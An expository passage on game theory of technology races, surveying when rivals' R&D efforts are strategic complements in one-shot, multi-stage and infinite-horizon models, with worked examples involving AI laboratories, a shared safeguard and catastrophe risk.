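# Strategic complementarity in multi-stage and dynamic technology races

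## Races, strategic complements and games with a state

A technology race is a contest in which two or more parties spend money and labour to be the first to reach some advance, such as a patentable drug, a weapon or a more capable AI system. Economists have used game theory to study such races since the late 1960s, mostly with firms and patents in mind. Much of that work concerns how rivals react to one another. Actions are strategic complements if a player's best action rises when a rival's action rises, and strategic substitutes if it falls.

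Whether one AI developer's caution will spread to the others depends on whether their efforts are strategic complements or substitutes. Under complements, a party that holds back also slows its rival, whereas under substitutes the rival speeds up and offsets part of the slowdown. It is often clear which case applies in the simplest models, where each player chooses once and a single success ends the race. But most real races have many steps, and effort today changes who is ahead tomorrow.

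### The one-shot race

The usual starting point is Lee and Wilde's (1980) model of firms competing over one invention, from *Market structure and innovation*. In the two-player version, each player chooses a level of effort, meaning how much it spends per unit of time to raise its chance of making the advance, and keeps to it until one of them succeeds. Effort can be measured by the hazard rate h it produces, which is the chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far. With h = 2 and time in years, a player working alone would succeed after half a year on average.

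Let effort h cost h² per unit of time, so doubling h quadruples spending. Lee and Wilde allow a more general link between spending and success, but the square keeps the algebra short. The rival succeeds at rate H. The first to succeed collects a prize V, the other gets nothing, and both stop spending. Both discount future money at rate r.

Since the race ends at rate h + H and money shrinks at rate r, a stream of one unit per year that lasts until the end is worth 1/(r + h + H) today. The player wins V at rate h and pays h² meanwhile, which gives

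payoff = (Vh − h²) / (r + h + H).

Write k for r + H, the part of the denominator outside the player's control. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives (V − 2h)(k + h) = Vh − h², which simplifies to h² + 2kh − Vk = 0. The positive root is the best response:

h = √(k² + Vk) − k.

Its slope in k is (2k + V) / (2√(k² + Vk)) − 1. This is positive because (2k + V)² exceeds 4(k² + Vk) by V². So h rises with H, and the efforts are strategic complements.

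With V = 10 and r = 1, a player's best response is 2.32 to an idle rival and 2.90 to a rival with H = 1. In equilibrium, each player's effort is the best response to the other's. Setting H = h in the first-order condition gives 3h² − 8h − 10 = 0, so both players choose an effort of 3.59.

The reason follows from the first-order condition, which can be rewritten as h = (V − W)/2, where W is the player's expected payoff while the race is still running. Winning brings in V but ends a race worth W, so the gain from winning is V − W. A faster rival lowers W, from 5.37 when the rival is idle to 4.20 when H = 1 and 2.81 in equilibrium. This raises the gain from winning, so the player exerts more effort. Effort approaches a ceiling of V/2 = 5 as the rival becomes very fast and W goes to zero.

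In this model, one player's restraint leads the other to show restraint too, but the effect is rather weak. If one player drops from 3.59 to 2.59, the other's best response falls by 0.20, to 3.40, about a fifth of the first player's reduction.

### How costs and the loser's payoff change the sign

Lee and Wilde were revising the model in Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), which is nearly the same race except that each firm pays for all its research up front, whoever wins. With the same numbers the payoff becomes Vh/(r + h + H) − h², where h² is now a single payment. As H increases from zero, the best response rises very slightly and then falls. It is 1.12 against an idle rival, 1.06 when H = 1 and 0.67 when H = 5.

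In Loury's model, a firm's effort rises with rivalry only while its own hazard rate exceeds its rivals' combined rate plus the discount rate r. Identical firms cannot meet this condition in a symmetric equilibrium, because each firm's hazard rate is no higher than its rivals' combined rate. Each firm therefore invests less when more firms enter, although the first success still comes sooner on average. In Lee and Wilde's version of the model, each firm invests more when more firms enter.

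Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explains the disagreement. If the cost is sunk at the start, an extra rival lowers a firm's expected reward without changing its expected cost, so the firm spends less. If spending is a flow that stops when somebody wins, an extra rival also lowers the expected cost, because the race will be shorter. Reinganum argues that the flow version is more realistic because a beaten firm can and would stop spending. That seems right for salaries but less so for a specialised plant, and many projects involve both.

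The loser's payoff matters as much as the timing of costs. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) lets the loser earn a payoff L by imitating the winner. A rival's success then moves the player from W to L, and the efforts are complements when L is below W and substitutes when L is above it. In the example, the threshold is L = 5.37, the value of the race against an idle rival. The best response rises with H throughout when L is below this threshold, falls when L is above it, and is constant at 2.32 when L equals it.

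An older test, which Doraszelski credits to Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), compares the player's effort against an idle rival with its effort against an infinitely fast one. Here the two efforts are 2.32 and (10 − L)/2, which are equal at the same value of L.

| Rival's hazard rate H | Lee and Wilde: flow cost, loser gets 0 | Doraszelski: flow cost, loser gets 10 | Loury: up-front cost, loser gets 0 |
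|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Equilibrium, H = h | 3.59 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

The last column can be compared with the others only in the direction of movement, because paying h² once is a different cost from paying h² every year.

When the loser does as well as the winner, the race becomes a waiting game, in which each firm would prefer the other to do the work. In Doraszelski's example, firms in a winner-take-all race each put in effort of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would maximise their joint profit. If the loser also receives the full prize, they each put in 0.073, less than the 0.129 that would maximise joint profit.

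Results also vary with the research technology. *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races* (Müller and Upmann, 2026) models when firms choose to invest, letting the joint discovery rate grow more or less than proportionally with the number of active firms. When the rate grows less than proportionally, following is unattractive and firms hurry to be first, but if it grows sufficiently more than proportionally, moving early has no advantage and firms invest at the same time. So even in a single-step race, the claim that one firm's effort encourages its rivals' effort depends on particular assumptions about costs, prizes and technology.

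### What supermodular games deliver

The general theory behind these examples is that of supermodular games. A payoff has increasing differences in two variables if the gain from raising one grows as the other rises; for smooth payoffs, this means the cross-derivative is never negative. In a supermodular game, each player's own actions reinforce one another, and each player's payoff has increasing differences in their own and rivals' actions. When each player chooses only one variable, as in the race above, the condition on own actions holds automatically, so only the condition on rivals' actions needs checking.

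In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm gains less from extra effort when an idle rival speeds up slightly, if the firm's own effort is below 0.83. The payoff therefore lacks strategic complementarity in that range, but its logarithm has it everywhere. The logarithm, log(Vh − h²) − log(r + h + H), has the cross-derivative 1/(r + h + H)², which is always positive. Taking logarithms doesn't change which effort is best, so the firm's best response still rises with the rival's effort. Vives and Vravosinos's (2024) survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*, reports that patent races in general have this logarithmic form of complementarity under mild assumptions.

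The device is less helpful in a race with several steps, where a player adds today's payoff to the payoffs it expects later. Vives and Vravosinos point out that the weaker conditions that are enough for rising best responses in a single game may hold for each of these payoffs but fail for their sum.

Applications rely mostly on two results. First, a supermodular game always has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, even when payoffs are neither smooth nor concave. Second, one can find them by letting the players respond to each other in turn. In the example, the best responses rise from zero effort through 2.32, 3.33, 3.55 and 3.59, and fall from the maximum of 5 through 3.80 and 3.63 toward the same equilibrium. The largest and smallest equilibria therefore coincide here, but in other games they can be far apart, with further equilibria between them.

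The other result is that if a parameter raises the gain from higher actions for every player, both the largest and the smallest equilibrium move up. If the prize rises from 10 to 12, for example, a player facing an unchanged rival would raise its action from 3.59 to 4.14. But the rival also speeds up, so the new equilibrium is 4.27. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, calls the extra movement a multiplier effect. The direction of the change can be predicted without knowing the size of every quantity, because the players' reactions to each other can only add to the direct effect.

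The theory also ranks equilibria when a game has positive spillovers, meaning that each player's payoff rises when rivals raise their actions. The largest equilibrium is then best for every player. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's effort lowers a player's payoff, so by the same reasoning the players would be best off in the equilibrium with the least effort.

Reversing the order of one player's actions, so that less effort counts as the "higher" action, makes a two-player game with strategic substitutes supermodular. Equilibria still exist, but supermodularity no longer implies that both players speed up or slow down together. Vives and Vravosinos therefore hold that complementarity has little predictive power without further structure.

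### Adding a state

In Lee and Wilde's race, the past has no effect. A player that has worked for ten years without success is as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that began this morning, provided both spend the same. Multi-stage and dynamic races add a state, a set of variables through which the past affects the present. The state might be the number of steps each player has left, its stock of knowledge, or its factories and equipment. In a race of several steps, the leader is the player with fewer steps left and the laggard is the one with more.

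A law of motion describes how today's state and actions produce tomorrow's state. A Markov strategy is a rule that picks an action from the current state alone, regardless of how play got there. Markov strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' from every state, including states that play may never reach. The equilibrium is monotone if every player's action moves in one direction as the state rises.

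What a player expects to earn from a given state onward is its continuation value. With this notion the one-shot formula carries over to a single stage of a longer race. Let W be the player's value at the current state, A its value if it makes the next advance itself, and B its value if the rival does. Then

rW = h(A − W) + H(B − W) − h²,

with h chosen to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The left side is the return the player would require on an asset worth W, and the right side is the expected gain from its own success, plus the expected change from the rival's, minus the cost of effort. Doraszelski writes the one-shot race in this way, with the prize in the place of A and the loser's payoff in the place of B. The best response becomes h = √(k² + Ak − BH) − k. In a longer race, however, A and B are no longer given from outside; they depend on how both players will behave later.

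An open-loop plan is a path of actions fixed at the start that does not respond to what rivals later do. A player facing an open-loop rival takes the rival's path as given, whereas a player facing a Markov rival must account for how its own progress will change the rival's effort.

The two approaches usually give different equilibria, but Reinganum found a race in which they agree. Firms in this race build up stocks of knowledge, and each can base its effort on every firm's stock, but in equilibrium effort depends only on the date. This happens because Reinganum assumes that each further unit of knowledge is equally likely to bring success, however much the firm has already gathered. Reinganum notes that the result does not extend to other probability distributions.

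### Three questions about survival

Once a race has a state, "does complementarity survive?" can mean three things, and the answers can differ within one race.

Stage complementarity is the closest to the one-shot property. It holds when a player's best current effort rises with the rival's current effort while the continuation values A and B stay fixed. Doraszelski's condition applies directly, so stage complementarity holds when B is below W, that is, when the rival's next advance would leave the player worse off than it is now. This fairly mild requirement fails if the player can profit from the rival's step, for instance by copying it cheaply.

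Contemporaneous complementarity is a property of the value function, which gives a player's expected payoff from each state onward. Vives and Vravosinos define it as increasing differences, in equilibrium, between a player's own state and its rivals' states. A separate theorem gives conditions that guarantee it in games with a fixed number of stages. If the state measures progress, the property means that a step forward is worth more to a player whose rival is further along. This may or may not hold in a given race. When the rival is close to the prize, a step that draws the player level may decide the race, but a step that still leaves the player far behind may be worth almost nothing.

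Intertemporal complementarity means that a rise in one player's state today raises the rival's later action or state. If the rise lowers them, the relation is intertemporal substitutability. Suppose that one of two evenly placed laboratories pauses for a year. Under stage complementarity, the other reduces its effort during that year, but it may still make some progress and end the year ahead. Its next move depends on how effort varies with position. If it relaxes once it leads, the paused laboratory has time to catch up. If it speeds up to finish, it can undo in the following year any slowdown the pause achieved. Only a rival committed to an open-loop plan would do neither, because it fixed its later effort before the pause began.

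## Folding the future back: conditions for races with a fixed number of stages

In a two-stage race, the shortest in which players have a later stage to anticipate, two laboratories first choose how much groundwork to do, w₁ and w₂. Each then sees the other's choice and chooses its effort in a final contest, s₁ and s₂. To solve the game by backward induction, one first finds the second-stage equilibrium for every possible pair of first-stage choices, and then the first-stage choices of players who foresee those equilibria.

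Write w for the pair (w₁, w₂) and s*(w) for the second-stage equilibrium that follows it. If laboratory 1's payoff over both stages is u₁(s, w), its payoff as seen from the first stage is

V₁(w) = u₁(s*(w), w),

where the subscript keeps V₁ apart from the prize V. The second stage has dropped out as a separate choice, which leaves a one-shot game in groundwork. If V₁ has increasing differences in w₁ and w₂, laboratory 1's best level of groundwork rises with its rival's. Since w is the state in which the second stage begins, this is contemporaneous complementarity.

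Watanabe and Yamashita (2017), in *Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities*, point out that a game can have strategic complementarity at every stage but lack it as a whole. Such a game may have no Markov perfect equilibrium unless the players randomise.

### The seven parts of the cross-derivative

Suppose that payoffs are smooth and that small changes in w move the second-stage efforts smoothly. More groundwork by laboratory 1 affects V₁ directly and also by changing both laboratories' later efforts. The change in its own later effort has no first-order effect, because laboratory 1 already chooses s₁ optimally and a tiny move away from an optimum costs nothing. This leaves

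∂V₁/∂w₁ = ∂u₁/∂w₁ + (∂u₁/∂s₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₁).

Groundwork levels are complements if this gain grows with w₂. Differentiating it with respect to w₂ gives the sum of the seven terms below, where u stands for u₁.

| Name | Term | Conditions that keep it from being negative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interaction | ∂²u/∂w₁∂w₂ | Increasing differences in w₁ and w₂ |
| Own follow-through | (∂²u/∂w₁∂s₁)(∂s₁*/∂w₂) | Increasing differences in w₁ and s₁; s₁* rises with w₂ |
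| Rival's follow-through | (∂²u/∂w₁∂s₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₂) | Increasing differences in w₁ and s₂; s₂* rises with w₂ |
| Prepared rival | (∂²u/∂w₂∂s₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₁) | Increasing differences in w₂ and s₂; s₂* rises with w₁ |
| Later contest | (∂²u/∂s₁∂s₂)(∂s₁*/∂w₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₁) | Increasing differences in s₁ and s₂; each laboratory's later effort rises with the other's groundwork |
| Curvature | (∂²u/∂s₂²)(∂s₂*/∂w₁)(∂s₂*/∂w₂) | u convex in s₂; s₂* rises with w₁ and w₂ |
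| Spillover | (∂u/∂s₂)(∂²s₂*/∂w₁∂w₂) | u increasing in s₂; s₂* supermodular in w |

The own follow-through term, for instance, is positive when the rival's groundwork leads laboratory 1 to work harder later and groundwork is worth more to a laboratory that will work hard later. The spillover term depends on how the rival's later effort responds to both laboratories' groundwork. If laboratory 1's groundwork raises that effort by more when the rival has done more groundwork, the term has the sign of ∂u/∂s₂, which is positive if the rival's effort helps laboratory 1 and negative if it hurts.

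*Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* (Vives, 2009) gives conditions under which none of these terms can be negative. The conditions, as Vives and Vravosinos state them, are that each player's payoff has increasing differences in every pair of variables and is increasing and convex in each rival's second-stage action, and that each rival's equilibrium action s* is supermodular in w. If the second stage has several equilibria, s* comes from the largest or the smallest.

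Increasing differences make the mixed derivatives of u non-negative. They also make s* rise with w, because more groundwork by either laboratory then raises both laboratories' gain from later effort. These two facts make the first five terms non-negative. Convexity, meaning that each further unit of rival effort helps at least as much as the one before, does the same for the curvature term. Making the spillover term non-negative requires both remaining conditions, that rivals' later actions help and that s* is supermodular.

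The condition on s* is harder to check than the others because one usually has to solve for the equilibrium first. One exception is a game with quadratic payoffs in which the first-stage actions shift the best responses by constant amounts. The equilibrium is then linear in w, so the spillover term is zero whether rivals help or hurt.

### Folding more than once

With three or more stages, the value from one fold becomes part of the payoff in the next. A player at the second-to-last date earns its current payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. The sum of two payoffs with increasing differences also has increasing differences. But the value depends on today's actions only through the law of motion, so whether it has increasing differences in those actions depends on the law of motion too.

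Suppose for simplicity that tomorrow's state is a single number x = f(a₁, a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are today's actions, and that its value to a player is V₁(x). The cross-derivative of that value in the two actions is

V₁′ · ∂²f/∂a₁∂a₂ + V₁″ · (∂f/∂a₁)(∂f/∂a₂).

Both parts are non-negative if the value is increasing and convex in the state and the law of motion is increasing and supermodular in the actions. *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* makes similar assumptions for games with any finite number of stages. Current payoffs must have increasing differences in every pair of variables, the law of motion must be increasing and supermodular, the equilibrium at each date must be continuous and supermodular in the state, and a convexity property must hold throughout. Each player's value function is then supermodular, and equilibrium actions rise with the state.

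The law of motion is less of a problem in a race where the state has one component for each player and each player's progress depends only on its own effort. The cross-derivative of the continuation value in the two efforts then has the same sign as the cross-derivative of the value function in the two players' positions. If the positions are complements in tomorrow's value function, that supports complementarity between efforts today.

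Watanabe and Yamashita use different assumptions and seek a monotone equilibrium, without asking whether the value function is supermodular. They allow chance to affect the state and assume finitely many actions, states and dates. Four of their eight conditions concern payoffs, and the other four concern transition probabilities. They do not use the assumptions that make equilibrium unique in Curtat's infinite-horizon theorem.

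Their proof works backwards from the last date. At that date, players in each state play a one-shot supermodular game, whose greatest equilibrium rises with the state. Players gain from a higher state and from higher actions by others, so their equilibrium payoffs also rise with the state. One date earlier, everyone therefore prefers to move to a higher state. By assumption, a player's action raises the chance of reaching a higher state by more when the others' actions are higher. The continuation value therefore reinforces the complementarity in current payoffs, so the earlier game is also supermodular. The same argument then applies to each earlier date, back to the first.

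In these theorems, a stage is a date at which everyone chooses, not a step toward the prize. The theorems apply most directly to races with a deadline. A race that runs until somebody finishes may have no last date from which to start the induction, even if winning takes only two advances.

### When the rival's effort hurts

Both sets of conditions include positive spillovers, an assumption that fits some kinds of competition well. Watanabe and Yamashita apply their theorem to firms that set prices and invest in the appeal of their own products. In their model, the appeal of a rival's product affects a firm only through the rival's price, and a higher rival price sends customers to the firm.

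In a winner-take-all race, the rival's effort lowers the player's payoff. In the Lee and Wilde example, if the rival raises its effort by one unit from the equilibrium level while the player's effort stays the same, the player's payoff falls from 2.81 to 2.51. A second unit reduces it to 2.26. The second drop is smaller than the first, so the payoff is convex in the rival's effort, as Vives's conditions require. But the payoff is decreasing in that effort, so the spillover term no longer has a guaranteed sign.

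A small example shows how much this can matter. Let laboratory 1's payoff be

u₁ = s₁(w₁w₂ + s₂/2) − s₁²/2 − D·s₂,

with the same formula for laboratory 2, the roles reversed. The number D measures the harm from the rival's later effort. The product w₁w₂ means that a laboratory gains most from later effort when both arrive well prepared. One could add the cost of groundwork without changing the cross-derivative, since that cost depends only on the laboratory's own choice.

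In the second stage, laboratory 1's best response is s₁ = w₁w₂ + s₂/2, so in equilibrium both efforts equal 2w₁w₂. Substituting these efforts into the payoff gives V₁ = 2(w₁w₂)² − 2D·w₁w₂, whose cross-derivative is 8w₁w₂ − 2D. When both laboratories do one unit of groundwork, the cross-derivative is 8 − 2D, which is the sum of 2 each from direct interaction, own follow-through and the later contest, and 2(1 − D) from the spillover term. The other three terms are zero.

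If D = 0, all of Vives's conditions hold and the cross-derivative is 8. If D = 3, the rival's effort is harmful and the spillover term is −4, but the cross-derivative is still positive, at 2, so complementarity holds. The cross-derivative becomes negative only when D exceeds 4. If D = 5, it is −2, and more groundwork by one laboratory reduces the other's gain from doing its own.

With negative spillovers, efforts are therefore no longer guaranteed to be complements, but they still can be, depending on the size of the terms. Similarly, Echenique (2001) points out in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* that, for games in general, most results in the theory rest on increasing best responses, for which supermodular payoffs are sufficient but not necessary.

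Whether groundwork levels are complements depends as much on how groundwork enters the payoff as on the harm from the rival's effort. If laboratory 1's later effort benefits only from its own groundwork, w₁ replaces w₁w₂ in its payoff. Its equilibrium effort is then linear, (4w₁ + 2w₂)/3, and the cross-derivative of V₁ is 8/9 for every value of D, so groundwork levels remain complements however much the rival's effort hurts laboratory 1.

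Relabelling actions so that they measure restraint instead of effort can restore positive spillovers, because a laboratory benefits from its rival's restraint. Convexity survives the change, and so do increasing differences, because both variables in each pair switch sign. But the condition on s* reverses. Second-stage restraint is supermodular in first-stage restraint only if second-stage effort is submodular in groundwork, meaning that one laboratory's groundwork raises its rival's later effort by less when the rival is better prepared. A race with this feature can satisfy Vives's conditions. The example with w₁w₂ has the opposite feature, so relabelling does not help there.

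Relabelling does not make Watanabe and Yamashita's argument apply to races either, because the argument requires every player to gain from a higher state. In a race, the state includes both players' progress. Laboratory 1's progress benefits laboratory 1 and harms laboratory 2, so the condition fails for one of them whichever direction counts as "higher".

In a race, s* may not even rise with w. A laboratory that sees its rival arrive far better prepared may scale back, in which case s₂* falls as w₁ rises. Several of the other terms can then turn negative too.

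### Complementarity between whole strategies

Folding back compares first-stage actions and assumes equilibrium play afterwards. A more ambitious approach compares complete strategies, which specify an action for every situation that could arise. Echenique took this approach in *Extensive-Form Games and Strategic Complementarities* (2000; journal version 2004). An extensive-form game spells out the order of moves. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after some sequence of moves, and an equilibrium is subgame-perfect if play is also an equilibrium in every subgame.

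Echenique proved that if such a game has strategic complementarities, its subgame-perfect equilibria form a non-empty complete lattice. This means that any set of these equilibria has a smallest equilibrium above them all and a largest one below them all. The game therefore has a largest and a smallest subgame-perfect equilibrium, as in the one-shot case. But Echenique also found that surprisingly few games have strategic complementarities in this sense.

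Feng and Sabarwal (2020), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games*, measured how few games meet Echenique's payoff conditions. In their games, two players each choose a low or high action, observe the result and then choose again. Each of the four first-stage outcomes leads to its own subgame with four possible results, so each player has sixteen payoffs and 32 payoffs define a game. The games that meet the conditions have measure zero, so a game picked at random would almost never meet them.

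The problem comes from subgames that are never reached. Consider the subgame after player 1 chooses low and player 2 chooses high. If player 2 chooses low instead, player 1's plan for this subgame doesn't affect the outcome, so planning the high action there is no worse than planning the low one. The payoff conditions imply that this remains true when player 2 chooses high and the plan does matter. A parallel argument, in which player 1 switches its own first move, implies that the low action is no worse than the high one, so player 1 must be indifferent between them. The same holds in the subgame after player 1 chooses high and player 2 chooses low. The conditions therefore force indifference in two of the four subgames, and in six of eight when there are three players.

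Feng and Sabarwal reply by dropping these payoff conditions and requiring only that each player's best responses increase. The set of qualifying games then has infinite measure, and Echenique's lattice result still applies if best responses also increase within each second-stage subgame. Their main example has two firms that first choose between an existing technology and an expensive new one, and then between low and high output. New technology and high output are the higher actions. The table gives firm 1's total payoff over both stages, with firm 1's choice first in each pair. Firm 2's payoffs are symmetric.

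| Technologies | Outputs: low, low | Low, high | High, low | High, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, old | 18 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Old, new | 6 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| New, old | 2 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| New, new | 4 | −4 | 1 | 13 |

If firm 2 keeps the old technology, firm 1 does best by keeping it too and producing little. It then earns at least 17, compared with at most 16 from the new technology. If firm 2 adopts the new technology, firm 1 still does best by keeping the old one, but it produces more and earns at least 14, compared with at most 13 from switching. Firm 1's best response therefore rises with firm 2's strategy, although only its output changes. In both subgame-perfect equilibria, the firms keep the old technology, produce little and earn 18 each. The equilibria differ only in what the firms would do if both had adopted the new technology.

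The payoff conditions still fail. Suppose firm 2 adopts the new technology and plans low output in every case. If firm 1 also adopts it and both produce little, firm 1 earns 4, whether or not it had planned high output for the case in which it kept the old technology. The payoff conditions then imply that high output cannot raise firm 1's payoff when it does keep the old technology, but high output raises it from 6 to 14. (The paper prints 15, but its tables give 14.) An earlier version, Feng and Sabarwal (2019), reaches the same kind of contradiction with a different example, where the numbers are 13 and 5.

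Infinite measure is weak evidence that a class of games is common. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number leaves best responses unchanged, so any set of games defined by best responses has infinite measure as soon as it contains a small region of games. Feng and Sabarwal's characterisation shows how demanding increasing best responses are. In any subgame that a player's best response leads to, one action must be best for that player whatever the rival does there. That action must also give the player a higher payoff than any they could have obtained by making the other first move.

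If all 32 payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a given player meets this requirement with probability 1/192, and both players meet it in about one game in 37,000. In one-shot games with two actions per player, both players meet the corresponding requirement in nine games out of sixteen.

The scarcity is weak evidence about races in particular, because it comes largely from ranking plans for situations that never arise. Folding back uses only the equilibrium payoffs of the four second-stage subgames. In the technology example, firm 1 gets 18 if both firms keep the old technology, 16 if only firm 1 switches, and 15 if only firm 2 switches. If both switch, firm 1 gets 13 if the firms then settle on high output and 4 if they settle on low output. With high output, switching lowers firm 1's payoff by two whatever firm 2 does, so increasing differences hold with equality.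 With low output, switching lowers it by two against a rival with the old technology and by eleven against a rival with the new one. Increasing differences then fail, even though the game's best responses increase in Feng and Sabarwal's sense.

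## Infinite horizons: when monotone Markov equilibria exist

A race without a deadline has no last date from which to start backward induction. Players can still follow stationary rules that base each action on the current state, regardless of the date. But the reasoning is circular, because today's best actions depend on tomorrow's values, which depend on the same rules. Curtat (1996), in *Markov equilibria of stochastic games with complementarities*, solved this problem for a class of stochastic games, which are games where the players' actions and chance together determine the next period's state.

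### Curtat's method

The method starts by guessing that each player's continuation value is some function that increases in the state. Adding its discounted expected value to today's payoff gives a one-period game for each state. Under Curtat's conditions, this game is supermodular and has a single equilibrium, in which actions rise with the state. The equilibrium payoffs form a new value function, which also increases in the state, so the step can be repeated. If the step returns the same function it started with, the corresponding actions are best today, given that everyone will follow the same rules tomorrow. These actions therefore form a Markov perfect equilibrium of the infinite game.

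Suppose, for example, that two laboratories depend on a shared safeguard, such as a common monitoring system, which in any period is either working or broken. Each laboratory earns 1 per period while it works and nothing while it is broken. Laboratory 1 chooses a level of care c₁ between 0 and 1 at a cost of c₁², and laboratory 2 does the same with c₂. A payoff next period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today. Let

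q = 2c₁ − c₁² + 2c₂ − c₂² + c₁c₂.

The chance that the safeguard works next period is q/6 if it is broken now and q/3 if it is working. Extra care by one laboratory therefore raises this chance more when the other is careful and when the safeguard is working.

The guess affects behaviour only through D, the amount by which a working safeguard raises the continuation value. Laboratory 1 maximises mq − c₁², where m is 0.15D in the broken state and 0.3D in the working state. The first-order condition is 2c₁ = m(2 − 2c₁ + c₂), and setting c₁ = c₂ gives equilibrium care of 2m/(2 + m). The payoffs at that level of care determine the next value of D.

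| Guess for D | Care if broken | Care if working | Updated D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.261 | 1.163 |
| 1.163 | 0.160 | 0.297 | 1.214 |
| 1.214 | 0.167 | 0.308 | 1.231 |
| 1.239 (fixed point) | 0.170 | 0.313 | 1.239 |

The laboratories' levels of care interact only through the term mc₁c₂, which makes them complements if D is positive and substitutes if D is negative. The guess therefore has to increase in the state.

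Curtat's theorem allows several actions per player and a state with several components. The table gives the conditions as Vives and Vravosinos list them, along with the purpose of each. A transition is stochastically increasing if a higher action or state today makes high states more likely tomorrow.

| Condition | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Payoffs in each period have complementarities among actions, and between actions and the state | Today's payoffs favour matching a rival's higher action and acting more in higher states |
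| Those payoffs rise with the state and with rivals' actions | The updated values rise with the state |
| The transition has the same complementarities | Expected future values reinforce those in today's payoffs |
| The transition is stochastically increasing in actions and the state | A higher state or a more active rival also improves a player's future |
| Payoffs and the transition are smooth and satisfy strict diagonal dominance | The one-period game has one equilibrium, which changes continuously with the guess |

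Diagonal dominance means that a player's own diminishing returns outweigh the combined effect of everyone else's actions on the gain from its own. With one action each, the condition on player 1's payoff is

∂²u₁/∂a₁² + ∂²u₁/∂a₁∂a₂ < 0.

In the safeguard example the two terms for the whole one-period payoff are −(2 + 2m) and m, so the condition holds easily.

Without diagonal dominance, the one-period game could have several equilibria, and a small change in the guess might make play jump from one to another. Watanabe and Yamashita explain that diagonal dominance leaves a single equilibrium and also limits how steeply values can change with the state. This allows the use of Schauder's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a compact, convex set of functions to itself leaves at least one function unchanged.

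By the theorem, a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium exists in which every player's action and value rise with the state. Stage complementarity holds in this equilibrium because the one-period game is supermodular at the equilibrium continuation values. Intertemporal complementarity also holds because more activity today makes a higher state more likely, and players do more in higher states. However, the values need only be increasing, so the theorem, unlike Vives's result for a fixed number of stages, does not establish contemporaneous complementarity.

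### Doing without diagonal dominance

Amir (2002), in *Complementarity and diagonal dominance in discounted stochastic games*, applied similar assumptions to games with a finite horizon and proved that the Markov equilibrium is unique. These games are also dominance solvable, meaning that only the equilibrium remains after players repeatedly discard strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever their rivals do. Over an infinite horizon, Curtat's theorem establishes that a monotone equilibrium exists but does not rule out others.

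Diagonal dominance involves second derivatives, so it cannot apply when players choose from a finite set of actions, as they do in Watanabe and Yamashita's theorem. The equilibrium in that theorem need not be unique. Watanabe and Yamashita also report that Amir later proved existence for infinite horizons from continuity, complementarity and monotonicity. All these results still assume that players gain from a higher state and from rivals' higher actions.

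Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, relax more of Curtat's conditions. Their existence theorem doesn't require diagonal dominance, complementarity between actions and the state, or payoffs that rise with the state. They start one sequence of updates from the highest possible values, always choosing the greatest equilibrium of the one-period game, and another from zero, always choosing the least. The values fall in the first sequence and rise in the second, and the limits are the greatest and least stationary equilibria. Since each update adds one period to a finite game, the method also links infinite-horizon equilibria to those of long finite games.

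In exchange, Balbus and colleagues restrict how the state can move. With some probability the game enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where everyone receives the lowest possible value. Otherwise the next state is drawn from distributions that do not depend on the actions. Higher actions make the absorbing state less likely, and this effect is stronger when other players' actions are also high. In one of their examples, partners decide each period whether to put in effort, and the partnership can collapse permanently if they do not.

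A catastrophe that ends the game for everyone has the same structure. Suppose two laboratories each earn 1 a year until a catastrophe and nothing afterwards. Being careful costs a laboratory 0.4 a year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe in a given year is 0.5 if neither laboratory is careful, 0.6 if one is and 0.9 if both are. A payoff next year is again worth 0.9 of the same payoff today.

If the value starts at 10, which is what earning 1 every year for ever is worth, both laboratories are careful in the greatest equilibrium of each update, and the value falls to 8.7, then to 7.65, and eventually to 3.16. If it starts at zero, neither is careful in the least equilibrium of each update, and the value rises through 1, 1.45 and 1.65 to 1.82. Both patterns are self-sustaining because care, which costs 0.4, raises the expected future payoff by 0.85 when the future is worth 3.16 and the rival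 is careful, but by only 0.16 when the future is worth 1.82 and the rival is careless.

The relaxed theorem no longer guarantees that equilibrium strategies are monotone in the state. In the shared safeguard example, suppose now that care matters more for repair than for maintenance, so that the chance of a working safeguard next period is q/6 if it is broken now and 1/2 + q/12 if it is working. The same calculation then gives care of 0.22 in the broken state and 0.11 in the working state. Within each period, each laboratory still takes more care when the other does, but both take less care when the safeguard is working. The theorem of Balbus and colleagues does not cover this example, because the example lacks the absorbing bad state, but the theorem allows the same pattern. They recover monotonicity by adding complementarity between actions and the state and requiring payoffs to rise with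 the state.

Vives and Vravosinos note that even without monotonicity in the state, the greatest and least strategies retain a form of intertemporal complementarity. If a player plans to do more in a later period, this raises everyone's expected values and therefore their actions today. *Markov Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Supermodular Games with Imperfect Private and Public Information* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2012) uses a similar method for games in which players observe signals.

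When a game has several equilibria, the players may not reach the greatest one. In an example from *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025), a one-shot supermodular game with private information, there is a monotone equilibrium in which both players choose the highest action, although the lowest is at least as good for each of them whatever the other does. If the equilibrium must withstand small mistakes, only the one with the lowest actions remains. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) studies adjustment that moves only up or only down from a given starting point, also in one-shot games. Neither paper extends Curtat's theorem to players with opposed interests.

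### Very many small players

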